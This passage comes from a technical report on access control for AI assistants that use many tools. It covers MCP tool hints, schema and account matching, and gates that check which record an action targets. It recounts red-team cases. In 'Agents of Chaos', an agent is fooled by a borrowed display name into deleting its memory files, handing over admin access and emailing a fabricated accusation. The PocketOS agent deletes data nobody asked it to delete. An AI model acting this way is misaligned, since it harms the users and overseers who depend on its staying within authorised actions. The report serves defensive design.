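| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | no |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with people or systems outside a closed set? | yes |

By default, a host should treat a tool without annotations as high-risk. In Railway's token form, by contrast, choosing no workspace gave access to the whole account. In practice, many servers have no annotations, and not every host follows the defaults.

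All four are hints that MCP does not enforce, so an untrusted server can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files. Hints from a server the firm runs are more useful. A host might let the assistant call that server's read-only tools freely but ask Ines to confirm any destructive call. This is the most common use of annotations today.

Even accurate hints are too coarse for many policies. If the document store had separate tools for commenting, suggesting and editing, its maker would probably mark the first two as additive and the third as destructive, so the hints wouldn't distinguish commenting from suggesting. An honest maker could also mark sharing a folder with the public as non-destructive, because it destroys nothing. And each hint applies to every call to a tool, so `execute_sql` has to count as destructive even when a query only reads a row.

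One of the hints, `openWorldHint`, can mean different things on different servers. The project's review notes that "external" might mean outside the company's network on one server and outside a single computer on another. Two honest makers could therefore give the same tool different values, and a rule that depends on the hint would then behave differently on the two servers.

Developers have proposed more annotations, including ones for secrets and sensitive data. By July there were six separate proposals, according to Model Context Protocol, and an interest group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic is reviewing them. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists several open questions, including whether annotations should be able to change from call to call, which would help with `execute_sql`, and whether a few simple hints are better than a rich vocabulary. For now, a firm that needs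 to distinguish "comment" from "suggest" has to do so in its own mapping.

### How accurately language models match terms

Most of the evidence comes from schema matching, the search for corresponding columns in two databases. The results range from perfect to poor, depending mainly on the data.

In an easy case, *Automatic End-to-End Data Integration using Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and human engineers each found all 67 correct matches. The model had a written description of every column in the target design. A conventional program that compared the values in the columns did very badly on the same data, largely because the databases had few values in common.

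*Correspondences as Decisions* (Li and Zhang, 2026) used a much larger collection, with 561 matching cases from six families of benchmarks. The two best methods put a correct column first about 90% and 91% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. Li and Zhang illustrate the typical difficulty with a column named `figo_grade` from cancer records, which could match `figo_stage` or `tumor_grade`. FIGO is a system for classifying gynaecological cancers. The column's name shares "figo" with one candidate and "grade" with the other, but a cancer's stage (how far it has spread) is different from its grade (how abnormal its cells look).

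The best settings for a matching system can also vary from column to column. In *No Fixed Configuration Is Best*, Kirlik, Zheng and Sriram (2026) tested a system on 41 tasks. By default, it paired each table with a single table in the other database and searched only there. Its first answer was right for 75.7% of columns, averaged over the tasks, and for 83.1% without the restriction. But neither setting was always better, even within one table. The system matched a currency column correctly only with the restriction, because otherwise it chose a column of the same name in an unrelated table. It matched an invoice number correctly only without the restriction, because the right match was outside the paired table. Running both settings and having a language model choose wherever the answers differed raised accuracy to 91.5%, at a cost of about one cent per column.

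Accuracy is lower on hard medical schemas. *ConStruM* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, an older model, on matching a database of hospital records to OMOP, a common format for medical research. The model was right in about 62% of 155 decisions, and in 68% on a smaller set with synthetic patients. Newer models would probably do better, but Kirlik and colleagues' 91.5% is an average over tasks and does not show how well their system did on this one.

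Matching whole ontologies is harder still, especially when one term corresponds to a combination of others. *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data* (2025) measured performance with the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program finds most of the true matches and proposes few false ones. The best score on a set of ontologies about conferences was 0.55 for one-to-one matches and 0.24 for combinations. Both scores came from a small model, Qwen3-14B, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do. But combinations are common among permissions. "May change a customer's record" might correspond in another tool to the right to edit a row, plus membership of a team, minus a list of locked fields.

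None of these studies matched permissions, so their scores are only a rough guide. Some also don't allow for a term having no counterpart, which matters a great deal for access. Li and Zhang's system ranks all the candidates for every column, so there is always a top match, and users must decide when a match is too weak to accept. In *ConStruM*, the model had to choose a match every time. A system that does well on these tests might still match "production" to a term in the chat service even if the chat service has no equivalent.

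### Why a high average is weak assurance

The firm's inventory has 24 lines. If a model had a 91.5% chance of matching each line correctly, and its errors were independent, its chance of getting all 24 right would be 0.915 to the power of 24, or about 12%. On average it would make two mistakes. With 99% accuracy, its chance of getting every line right would be 79% for this firm, but about 48% for a firm with 12 tools and 72 lines.

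One mistranslation in an access policy may be enough to cause damage, because an agent that fails with one tool often tries others until something works. Even an agent with no malicious intent can therefore find the tool where "delete" is mistranslated.

An average also counts all mistakes equally. Confusing "comment" with "suggest" lowers it as much as confusing "hide" with "destroy", though only the second mistake can lose a year of orders. The calculation also treated the errors as independent, which they are unlikely to be. They probably cluster around terms that look alike but differ in meaning, like `figo_grade` and `figo_stage`, and a person who checks the model's work quickly is likely to miss the same ones.

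These systems are better used to find the lines that need careful checking. In the tests by Kirlik and colleagues, the results from the two settings differed on 26% of columns. A firm could run its own matching twice in different ways, then have an engineer check every line where the results differ and every line that involves an irreversible operation.

### The case for model interpretation

A firm still doesn't need to map everything by hand. Stein counted more than 177,000 public tools, and no organisation is going to map them all. A language model can make a reasonable attempt at using an unmapped tool as soon as it has read the description, without a committee or prior agreement between the makers. FIPA's ontology agent, by contrast, could translate only where a mapping already existed.

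A model can also use context, whereas a fixed mapping translates "copy" the same way every time. A model that has Ines's whole sentence can work out that the "old copies" are probably documents with the old address, and it can ask her if it isn't sure. Petrova and colleagues argue that earlier agents failed to spread mainly because they lacked this kind of general ability, and that better standards alone would not have been enough. That seems right, given how well current models handle ordinary language.

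However, when the model interprets terms during a call, an auditor can't review the translation beforehand, and the model may read "assigned" differently from one call to the next. With an unfamiliar tool, the model also depends on a description written by the tool's maker, who may have been careless or dishonest. Yuan and colleagues recommend that mappings give the same result every time, have version numbers, and record which rule produced each translation. They also recommend that the system ask for clarification or refer the matter to a person when a translation is ambiguous or loses information.

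It makes sense, then, to choose a method based on how the translation will be used. If the model is looking for a document or wording a reply, a misreading usually just means trying again, so the model can interpret terms freely. If the translation determines whether an action is allowed, the firm should use a written mapping to its policy's terms. A model can draft that mapping, but a person should approve it before any tool uses it. Pairwise mappings are worth the extra work for the few tools that exchange permissions directly, such as the two document stores in the lawyer's case.

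The firm could still let the assistant use a tool that has no approved mapping, with a credential that only permits reading, and add more access once somebody has filled in the tool's lines of the inventory. The limit has to be in the credential because an agent can bypass a rule in the host, as the agent at PocketOS would have done.

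## Matching people, accounts and agents across systems

Under the mapping the firm has now approved, an employee is "assigned" to an account in the customer database if they appear in its "owner" field. For Halden Foods, that field contains `ividal2`. The request to change the address came from chat user 80317, whose display name is Ines Vidal. Before the assistant can apply the policy, the firm has to know whether these two user accounts belong to the same person. If it wrongly matches them, the rule will give one employee access to another's customers, even though it was translated correctly.

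### Identifiers and attributes

An identifier is a value that a system assigns to one account to recognise it later. An attribute is something the system records about the account, such as a name, an email address or a job title. Engineers often use attributes as identifiers because people can read them and most tools record them. But an attribute can later belong to someone else, and users can choose some attributes freely.

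OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth, lets people sign in to one service with an account from another, as with a "Sign in with Google" button. The service receives a signed ID token containing statements about the user, called claims. Like an access token, the ID token includes `iss`, the issuer, and `sub`, the subject, which is the issuer's own code for the user. According to the OpenID Foundation's *OpenID Connect Core 1.0*, a service can rely only on this pair to identify a user. An issuer must never reassign a subject value, but another issuer may use the same value for somebody else, so the service has to store both the issuer and the subject. The standard forbids using an email address, phone number, username or name as a unique identifier.

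| Value | Who controls it | How it can come to mean someone else | What it is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer plus subject | the issuer | it should never do so | recognising a returning account |
| Email address | whoever runs the domain | a new employee gets a former employee's address | contacting people and finding possible matches |
| Display name | usually the user | anyone can type the same name | showing who wrote a message |
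| Domain | whoever has registered it | the registration lapses and someone else buys it | checking which organisation an account belongs to today |

Issuer plus subject can't match accounts across applications in Entra ID, Microsoft's directory of accounts for organisations. The subject value is different for each application, as Woodruff of the security firm Semperis explains. The document store and the customer database would receive different values for Ines, and an engineer who compared them would conclude that she was two people. This protects privacy, since two services can't use the value to combine their data about someone. To match accounts, the firm can use Entra ID's separate object ID, which stays the same across applications within one organisation.

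### Email addresses in Microsoft Entra ID

In June 2023, Omer Cohen of the security firm Descope disclosed nOAuth, a weakness in some applications that accept sign-ins from Entra ID. These applications identified users by the email claim. But Entra ID lets an administrator enter any email address for a user, even one at a domain the organisation doesn't own, because organisations need to add guests from elsewhere. An application could therefore mistake a user in one tenant (a customer organisation's separate area in a shared service) for a user in another.

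Entra ID treated the email address as contact information, while the applications treated it as proof of identity. Microsoft's *Potential Risk of Privilege Escalation in Azure AD Applications* (2023), which uses Entra ID's old name, told developers never to use the email claim for authorization. Microsoft also stopped sending unverified addresses to most applications, and those registered since June 2023 don't receive them by default.

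These measures did not fix every older application. In late 2024, Woodruff's team tested 104 applications from Microsoft's own gallery and found that nine, including a personnel system, were still vulnerable. The team chose the 104 because anyone could sign up for them, so the 9% rate may not hold for other applications. Some vendors believed they had already fixed the problem. Customer precautions, such as requiring a second factor at sign-in, don't help, because the false sign-in happens in another tenant.

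The full remedy is to recognise users by issuer and subject. Many applications also let one person sign in through several providers and merge the accounts if the email addresses match. Descope recommended sending a confirmation link to the address before merging accounts, and Woodruff found that many of the applications that passed his test did this.

### Company domains with new owners

A service that identifies users by email address can let a new holder of an address into the previous holder's account. In *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google's OAuth Flaw*, Ayrey describes buying a failed startup's domain and creating new Google accounts at the old addresses. He could then get into former employees' accounts at Slack, ChatGPT, Zoom and several other services, because they recognised users by email address and domain, which had not changed. The most sensitive accounts were in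 personnel systems, which contained tax documents and social security numbers.

Ayrey estimates that more than 10 million accounts are at risk, based on 100,000 available domains and an assumed ten employees per domain and ten services per employee. But he also estimates that only half of startups use Google for email, which would reduce the figure to about 5 million. Nobody has measured how many of those accounts still exist.

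The subject value should have prevented this, because the new Google accounts would have had new ones. Google tells developers that the value is unique, never reused and never changed. Ayrey disputes this. A staff engineer at a large technology company told him that the value changed in about 0.04% of logins, or hundreds of users in a week, so services couldn't rely on it. Google told SC Media's *Millions of online accounts tied to failed startups can be taken over* that it had seen no evidence of such changes. (SC Media gives the rate as 0.4%, ten times the figure in Ayrey's own article.)

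One engineer's remark is weak evidence against an explicit guarantee, so services should probably use the subject value and plan for rare exceptions. If a login has a known email address but a new subject value, the service can ask for other proof before opening the old account. A confirmation email works against nOAuth but would not help here, because the domain's new owner would receive it.

Google at first declined to change anything, as The Hacker News' *Google OAuth Vulnerability* (2025) also reported. Google reopened the case in December 2024, paid Ayrey a $1,337 reward and later added a prominent warning to its documentation against using email addresses as identifiers. It also advises firms that are closing down to delete their accounts with outside services, though a bankrupt firm may have nobody left to do this.

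### Account linking in ServiceNow

ServiceNow makes software that large organisations use for tasks such as handling IT support requests. Employees can message the software from other programs, including Slack, and it must then match each message to one of its own users.

In October 2025, the security company AppOmni reported that ServiceNow made this decision on very weak evidence in its new connections for AI agents. An outside program had to present a secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same one to all its customers. The program also had to supply a user's email address, and ServiceNow then treated the message as coming from that user without further proof. Anyone who had the secret could therefore pass as any user whose address they knew.

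A different secret for each customer would have kept strangers out, but it would still have identified only the program. The program supplied an email address to identify its user, and ServiceNow had no way to check that the address was really that user's. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when an account is linked, which would have required proof from the person.

According to AppOmni, the impersonation alone would have done little harm, because the replies went to an address the impostor didn't control. AI agents made the problem critical, because ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create records in any table. An impostor posing as an administrator could have used that agent to create a real administrator account.

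ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts within a week and removed the example agent. NIST's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the severity score ServiceNow assigned, 9.3 out of 10. In January 2026, Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* reported no known attacks. ServiceNow classified the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges", which describes the example agent well but doesn't explain how a stranger could become an administrator.

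### A borrowed display name

Ordinary software matched the accounts in the Microsoft, Google and ServiceNow cases, but a language model can make the same mistake in conversation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts, their own computers and access to the chat service Discord, and invited twenty researchers to try to break them over a two-week period.

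One agent named Ash had an owner called Chris. In the eighth case study, another researcher asked Ash for sensitive information and Ash refused. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash refused again because the account's user ID had not changed.

The researcher next opened a private channel with Ash, still under the name "Chris". In that channel, Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It accepted the researcher as its owner, apparently because of the name and the tone of the messages, and began preparing to shut itself down. It also deleted the files that stored its memory and settings, and let the researcher rename it and reassign administrative access.

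Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord user ID into the agent's instructions so the agent can check it in every channel. They call this a partial remedy because it works only on Discord. An agent that also receives email and messages from other services would need a reliable identifier for its owner on each service, and some services may not provide one.

The remedy is also weak in this setup because the agents could edit their own instructions. An impostor who got past the check once could replace the owner's ID with their own. A safer design would store the ID where the agent cannot edit it and have the host compare it with the sender's ID before allowing a privileged action. The model could still misjudge who was speaking, but that mistake alone would not let an impostor delete anything.

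This was one agent running one model, Kimi K2.5. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. The same trick worked on Ash again in a later case study, when someone posing as "Chris" got it to email its contacts a fabricated accusation against a named person, but this is little evidence about other agents. The refusal in the first channel shows that the model could use the right identifier, but nothing made it do so every time.

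### Links without a shared identifier

The most reliable way to link two accounts is to have their owner sign in to both in one session. For example, Ines signs in to the chat service and then to the customer database, and her firm stores the two identifiers as a pair. If the firm's staff directory created both accounts, the firm can take the pair from the directory instead. Neither method involves comparing names or addresses.

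Some records can't be matched this way, so the firm has to infer the match. A former colleague may have typed "I. Vidal" into an owner field, or an account may be older than the firm's directory. Deciding whether two records describe the same real thing is called entity resolution.

In 1969, Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, described a method that statisticians still use. A program compares two records field by field and reaches one of three decisions: a link, a non-link or a possible link, which needs more evidence. For each field, it needs two probabilities:

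- *m* is the probability of the observed result if both records describe the same person.
- *u* is the probability of that result if they describe different people.

The field's weight is the logarithm of *m* ÷ *u*. With logarithms to base 2, each extra point of weight doubles the strength of the evidence. Here is how it might work for Ines's chat account and a record in the customer database, using invented probabilities:

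| Result | *m* | *u* | *m* ÷ *u* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | 475 | 8.9 |
| Same first name | 0.90 | 0.01 | 90 | 6.5 |
| Same office | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Different phone number | 0.25 | almost 1 | 0.25 | −2.0 |
| All four | | | 42,750 | 15.4 |

The evidence is 42,750 times more likely if the records describe the same person than if they describe different people. The firm has 5,000 employees, so if exactly one of 5,000 database records belongs to Ines, the odds that a randomly chosen record is hers are 4,999 to 1 against. After the comparison, they are 42,750 to 4,999, or roughly nine to one in favour. That leaves about a 10% chance that the record belongs to somebody else, which is far too high for access to customer data.

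Adding the weights also assumes that the fields are independent. An email address such as `ines.vidal@` is usually made from the person's name, so a program that gave the address full weight would count the same evidence twice and be overconfident.

The program accepts a link if its total weight is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the weight is below a lower one, and leaves anything in between as a possible link. *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024) describes the choice of thresholds as subjective. In practice, people choose them by checking sample pairs by hand or measuring the quality of the links at different settings.

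### False merges and false splits

The thresholds determine the balance between two errors, which *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) calls false matches and missing matches. For accounts, these can be called false merges, where the firm treats two people as one, and false splits, where it treats one person as two.

When a rule grants access, a false merge is worse than a missed match, because people complain when a tool refuses them but may not notice when it allows too much.

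The opposite is true when a rule takes access away. If the firm dismisses someone and closes all the accounts it has linked to them, a false split leaves an account open. A rule that nobody may approve their own expenses also fails if the system records one employee's two accounts as belonging to two people. Until somebody has checked a possible link, a firm can therefore treat the accounts as belonging to two people when it grants access, and to one person when it revokes access or looks for conflicts of interest.

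Even a very accurate matching program makes a noticeable number of errors in a large firm. Suppose a program links 5,000 chat accounts to document-store accounts with a precision of 99.6%, meaning that 99.6% of its links are correct. It would make 5,000 × 0.004 = 20 wrong links. That precision would be excellent for a mailing list, but if the links determine access, up to 20 people's requests could run with somebody else's permissions.

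Errors accumulate when the firm joins links into chains. It might match the chat service to the document store, the document store to the customer database and the customer database to the cloud host. If the errors are independent, all three links are correct with probability 0.996³, or about 98.8%, so about 60 out of 5,000 chains would contain an error.

The errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since the program will mix up two employees with the same name at every step. If the same 20 employees had wrong links at every step, only 20 chains would contain an error, so the true number at this precision would lie between 20 and 60. The firm could also shorten the chains by linking every tool directly to its staff directory. Any two tools would then be two links apart, and the expected number of chains with an error between them would fall from 60 to about 40, even with the same matching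 program.

Many matching programs judge each pair of records separately. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) points out that this ignores transitivity, the rule that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. A program might link Ines's chat account to a document account, and the document account to a database account, but decide that the chat and database accounts belong to different people. At least one of these decisions is wrong, and a person should review them, because automatically merging all three accounts could turn one wrong link into several.

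Language models can also do the matching. Typically, a program puts two records into a prompt and the model classifies them as a match or not. Papadakis, Korovesis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ER*, object that this forces a decision even when the records don't contain enough evidence. Their example is "J. Smith, University of Athens", who works on data integration, and "John Smith", who has an address at the same university and publishes on entity matching. They may well be the same researcher, but the records don't prove it. An agent could instead look up more information, revise its estimate of whether they match, and ask a person if it was still unsure.

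This proposal has no test results yet. It fits Fellegi and Sunter's idea of a possible link better than a forced yes or no does. When a match determines access, though, an agent that searches the web for evidence may find a profile written by the person who would benefit from the match. An agent can gather evidence for a link, but the account's owner or an administrator should confirm the link before it carries any permissions.

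### Same person, different purpose

A link between two identifiers can be correct but unsuitable for deciding access. The Semantic Web had this problem with `owl:sameAs`, a standard way to state that two identifiers refer to the same thing. Formally, it requires that whatever is true of one is also true of the other. If one database lists a person's birthplace as Porto and another lists the same person's occupation as chemist, a program may infer that a chemist was born in Porto.

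*When owl:sameAs isn't the Same* (Halpin, Hayes and colleagues, 2010) examined how people used owl:sameAs statements. Some statements linked things that were the same only in a particular context. Others linked things that were only very similar, or linked a thing to a representation of it. Each link could be useful to the person who made it, but a program that applied the formal meaning could draw false conclusions from it.

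Permissions should not automatically carry over between accounts that are linked because they belong to the same person. Imagine that a consultant works for the example firm two days a week and for Halden Foods the other three, with an account at each. Linking her accounts is right for scheduling a meeting. But if a tool took the link to mean that both accounts have the same permissions, Halden Foods would gain access to the firm's internal files. An engineer may also have an everyday account and a separate one for administration, so that a mistake in the first can't damage a live system. Merging them because they belong to one person would remove that protection.

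Five people may also share one account, such as `sales@`, so it can't be linked to a single person. Customers can still send questions to the account, but when a request to delete a record comes from it, the account doesn't identify which of the five made the request.

For each link between two identifiers, the firm should therefore also store the relation ("same person", "shared by" or "used for administration by"), the purposes for which the link is valid, the evidence, who approved it and when to check it again. An entry might record that chat user 80317 and `ividal2` belong to the same person, that the link is valid for looking up assigned customers, and that Ines confirmed it by signing in to both. The assistant could then use the link to find her customers, but not to give her any of `ividal2`'s other permissions. It would still need a separate way to find the right record among those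 customers.

### Agents as principals

An AI agent also needs an identity. Some systems treat it as a user and others as an application, while some proposals treat it as a third kind of principal.

Giving an agent a user account is often easiest, because almost every tool supports one. The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues had their own email accounts and took part in Discord alongside people. The disadvantage is that any rule about staff then applies to the agent too. If the firm has shared its customer directory with all staff, a user account could give the assistant access to the whole directory without anyone having decided to grant it.

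OAuth treats the assistant as an application with its own `client_id`. Since `sub` can also refer to the application, a token may not identify Ines. By contrast, once ServiceNow's account linking had matched an outside agent's message to a user, ServiceNow processed the message under that user's account, so its permission checks treated the agent as the user.

SPIFFE is an industry standard for giving running programs a cryptographic identity. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that it identifies the infrastructure where a program runs, such as the machine or container, and not the model inside it. SPIFFE could prove that a request came from the firm's assistant server even if the server was running a model the firm had not approved.

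Ramil and colleagues want agents and human users to be two classes with no overlap. A system could then ask a person for proof that they are alive and human, and ask an agent for a fingerprint of its model, a record of how it normally behaves, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited authorization from a responsible person. They contrast this with an earlier framework by Huang and colleagues, which puts people and agents in one class and distinguishes them only by trust scores.

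The separation makes sense for the firm, because it would let the document store share a folder with all staff without sharing it with every agent. The rest of the proposal fits less well. Ramil and colleagues designed it for open markets where no trusted party keeps a register of agents, but the firm has a staff directory and can add the assistant to it. The firm also can't fingerprint a model it rents from a provider and never receives.

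| Approach | What it identifies | What it can leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| User account for the agent | an account that looks like an employee's | whether a person or a program is acting |
| OAuth application | the application | who asked, if the application obtained the token for itself |
| ServiceNow's account linking | the linked user | which agent is acting |
| SPIFFE | the running program and its infrastructure | which model is running, and for whom |
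| Ramil and colleagues' proposal | the agent, its model and a responsible person | how to fingerprint a rented model |

There is no common way yet to match people, accounts and agents across systems. Shapira and colleagues note that NIST, the US standards agency, announced an initiative on standards for agents in February 2026, with agent identity as one of its priorities.

Until a standard exists, the firm can give the assistant its own identity and record separately, for each task, which employee it is working for. If a tool accepts only user accounts, an administrator can create one for the assistant and keep that account out of every group meant for staff. The inventory should state whether each tool checks the assistant's permissions, Ines's or both. A server behind the tool might not receive Ines's identity, but that is a problem of passing on authority rather than of matching accounts.

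The firm also has to decide when an agent stops being the same agent. An administrator can replace an agent's model while its `client_id` and permissions stay the same. Someone may also start fifty copies under one identity, so a limit of ten deletions a day could apply to each copy or to all of them together. A new model or set of tools probably requires a fresh review of the agent's permissions, and each copy should have its own identifier in the logs so that an engineer can tell which one acted.

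## Identifying the exact resource before acting

With Ines's two accounts linked, the assistant can look up which customers are hers. She now types, "Send the launch document to the Northwind account." Before sending anything, the assistant has to identify which file and which customer she means. This is entity binding, deciding which record an instruction refers to before acting on it. It differs from entity resolution because the records are known to describe different things, and the uncertainty is about which ones Ines means.

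An agent usually starts with a search, then copies the identifier of one result into its next call. The results for "Northwind" in the customer database include Northwind Traders in Leeds (N-118) and Northwind Traders in Dublin (N-204). Both numbers exist, so a call with either one fits the tool's schema. Ines looks after both companies, so either one also passes a permission check. If she meant Dublin and the assistant picks Leeds, it will call the right tool but send her launch plans to the wrong company, and neither check will stop it.

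### Right tool, wrong record

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, treat the choice of tool and the choice of record as separate decisions. They write an action as *a* = ⟨*t*, *B*, *x*⟩, where *t* is the tool, *B* is the set of records the agent has chosen and *x* is everything else, such as the text of a message. If *t\** is the right tool and *e\** is the record the user meant, then for an action on one record *e*:

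- ToolCorrect(*a*) is 1 if *t* = *t\**, and 0 otherwise.
- EntityCorrect(*a*) is 1 if *e* = *e\**, and 0 otherwise.
- An entity binding failure is an action with ToolCorrect = 1 and EntityCorrect = 0.

If a request mentions several things, getting one record wrong makes the whole action a failure. When neither the request nor the data shows which record the user meant, Suresh Babu and Indukuri count any action on a particular record as unsafe, even if the guess turns out to be right.

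Most tests of tool use check whether the agent picked a suitable tool, filled in valid arguments and finished the task, so they can miss this kind of failure. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent guessed that its action would affect only staging. The incident is only a partial example, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### A gate between choosing and acting

Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a gate that runs after the model has chosen a tool and before the tool runs:

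1. Look up which kinds of record the tool needs. A tool for sending documents needs a recipient and a document.
2. For each phrase in the request, collect every plausible candidate. This step should err on the side of including too many.
3. Give each candidate a score from 0 to 1 for how well it fits the phrase.
4. Check that the best score is above a threshold, τ.
5. Check that the best score beats the runner-up by more than a margin, δ.
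6. Record the evidence for the choice, such as the document's owner and date.
7. If every required record passes both checks, run the tool. Otherwise, ask the user.

Here is how the gate might handle Ines's request, with invented scores, a threshold of 0.80 and a margin of 0.15:

| Phrase | Best candidate | Runner-up | Above 0.80? | Lead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the launch document" | Launch plan, version 3: 0.93 | Launch plan, version 2: 0.61 | yes | 0.32 | resolved |
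| "the Northwind account" | Northwind Traders, Leeds: 0.86 | Northwind Traders, Dublin: 0.79 | yes | 0.07 | not resolved |

The gate blocks the call, although the top two candidates both score above the threshold. The assistant asks, "Do you mean Northwind Traders in Leeds or in Dublin?" This question is better than "Which Northwind?" because it gives Ines the detail that distinguishes the two companies. She answers Dublin, so an agent that took the highest score would have sent the document to the wrong company.

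The gate can compare only the candidates that the search tool returns. If the tool leaves out inactive accounts or returns only the first ten results, the right record may be missing, and the best remaining candidate may look like a clear match. The inventory should therefore list what each search tool omits.

### How well the gate worked

Suresh Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tracking. They ran each task with every combination of five models, including Claude Opus and Llama 3.3, and six methods, for a total of 1,800 runs. Four of the methods told the agent to act, and the other two used a gate and let it ask.

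| Method | Correct | Wrong record | Did not act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act directly | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Hide tools unrelated to the request | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Show only tools needed for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0% |
| Give the agent a list of candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0% |
| Gate with threshold and margin | 31.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Gate plus tool filter and recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0% | 74.0% |

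No run used the wrong tool. Giving the agent a list of candidates did not change the overall rates, which suggests that the agent had trouble choosing between records rather than finding them.

The failures were concentrated in a few types of task:

| Type of ambiguity | Wrong record, for the four methods told to act |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Several versions of a document | 0% |
| Similar customer accounts | 0% |
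| Near-duplicate records | 0% |
| People or things with the same name | 20% |
| The same name in several systems | 20% |
| Choice depends on time, such as which launch event to move | 90–100% |
| No way to tell without asking | 92–100% |

The agents made no mistakes with similar customer accounts when the data was enough to identify the right one. Ines's request belongs in the last row because nothing in it indicates Leeds or Dublin. One failing model out of five would produce the identical 20% figures, so the other four may have handled shared names correctly.

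Each method had 300 runs, and agents that acted directly acted on the wrong record in 78 of them (26%). The published percentages imply that 65 of those 78 errors came from the 13 tasks in the last two rows. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many such tasks were included, and Suresh Babu and Indukuri deliberately varied the ambiguity of their tasks. They warn against reading the rate as an estimate of how often agents fail in real offices.

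The comparison also favours the gates on safety because the other four methods were told to pick a record, which made failure almost certain in tasks with no way to tell which record was right. An agent told to "ask if you aren't sure" might have done much better, but none of the six methods used that instruction without a gate.

Never touching a wrong record is weak evidence that the gates work well, since a program that refused every request would do the same. The first gate declined to act in 205 of its 300 runs, but only 25 of those runs involved tasks that nobody could have resolved without asking. Acting directly succeeded in 222 runs and the gate in 95, so in at least 127 runs the gate stopped an action that the direct method got right. The reported rate of unnecessary questions is still 0% because it counts only questions about tasks with no ambiguity, which excludes a needless question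 about two versions of a document.

The evidence supports using a gate this cautious for actions that can do serious harm, but not for every action. It also gives little basis for setting τ and δ, because the experiment implemented the gate through instructions to the model and did not measure calibrated scores. A firm could choose values by running old requests with known answers through the gate and checking how often the top-scoring candidate was right at each score.

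### Resources with different boundaries

Even when the assistant has identified the right record, a tool may affect more than that record. The PostgreSQL database can limit access to particular rows of a table. One example in PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* lets managers read and change only the accounts with their own name in the "manager" column, which is close to the rule the firm wants for Ines. But row policies don't apply to `TRUNCATE`, a command that empties a whole table. If the assistant had permission to use `TRUNCATE` and chose it to clear out Northwind's old rows, it would delete every other customer's rows too. The table's owner also normally bypasses row policies, so an MCP server that signs in as the owner can reach every row in the table.

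Row policies can also make an operation affect fewer rows than the agent expects. In another of PostgreSQL's examples, the user alice runs a command to change the password in every row. The database changes only her own row and returns "UPDATE 1" without an error. An agent that took the lack of an error as success could report that it had changed every password.

What a folder permission covers can change. Google Drive used to let people share a folder but remove a collaborator from one file in it, or reduce the collaborator's role on that file from editor to viewer, according to the University of Michigan. Google stopped allowing this from 22 September 2025 (*Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions*, 2025). Now, anyone with access to a folder has at least the same access to everything inside it, according to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*. The exception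 is a subfolder with "limited access", a setting that isn't available for single files.

If Ines asks the assistant to share the launch folder with Northwind, the assistant can find the right folder and still give Northwind the price list that a colleague keeps in it. To withhold the list, someone would first have to move it out of the folder or into a limited-access subfolder. An inventory made before the change would now be wrong if it listed a single file as the smallest unit.

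The same call to delete the same folder can also have different results for two employees. In a Google shared drive, a user with the "organizer" role deletes the folder and everything in it. A user with the lesser "file organizer" role may leave some limited-access subfolders behind, which Google then moves to the top level of the drive.

After finding the record, the gate should also work out everything the operation would affect. For a database command, it can count the matching rows with a read-only query. For a shared folder, it can list the files and the people who would gain access. If the result goes beyond what the user named, the assistant should choose a narrower operation or ask. The question should be specific, such as "This will share 14 files, including the price list", because "Share the launch folder?" doesn't give Ines a chance to notice the problem.

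### Resources that did not exist when the policy was written

An agent also creates records, and a policy written earlier may not cover them. If Ines asks for a report on late deliveries, the assistant might copy some customer rows into a new table to prepare it. PostgreSQL attaches row policies to individual tables, and a new table has none by default, so the copy lacks the original's protection.

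Access to the copy may then depend on a setting from years ago. Crunchy Data's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES* describes how an administrator can decide in advance who gets access to future tables. The setting does not affect existing tables, so checking those would not reveal it. In Crunchy Data's example, a database user lets everyone read any table that user later creates in one schema (a named group of tables). If the assistant's account had this setting, any employee who could use that schema could read the copied customer records, even though the rule on the original table still worked.

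A new resource can also come with its own permissions. When an agent rents a computer from a cloud host, the computer may have an identity that can read other data. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* that the same approved request can produce a computer limited to one task or one whose identity has much broader access. Permission to create a resource therefore does not determine what that resource may do. Cloud hosts already recognise part of this problem. Amazon, for example, requires one permission to start a computer and another to give it a particular role.

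Zhu and Wang want a broker, a program between the agent and the provider, to handle everything an agent acquires in six steps:

1. **Propose:** check that the agent may request this kind of resource.
2. **Reserve:** set aside the money or quota for it.
3. **Dispatch:** send the request to the provider.
4. **Quarantine:** hold whatever comes back where the agent can't use it.
5. **Resolve:** read the provider's own records to find out what the resource can actually do.
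6. **Activate:** make a fresh decision about whether the agent may use it, taking into account what the task already has.

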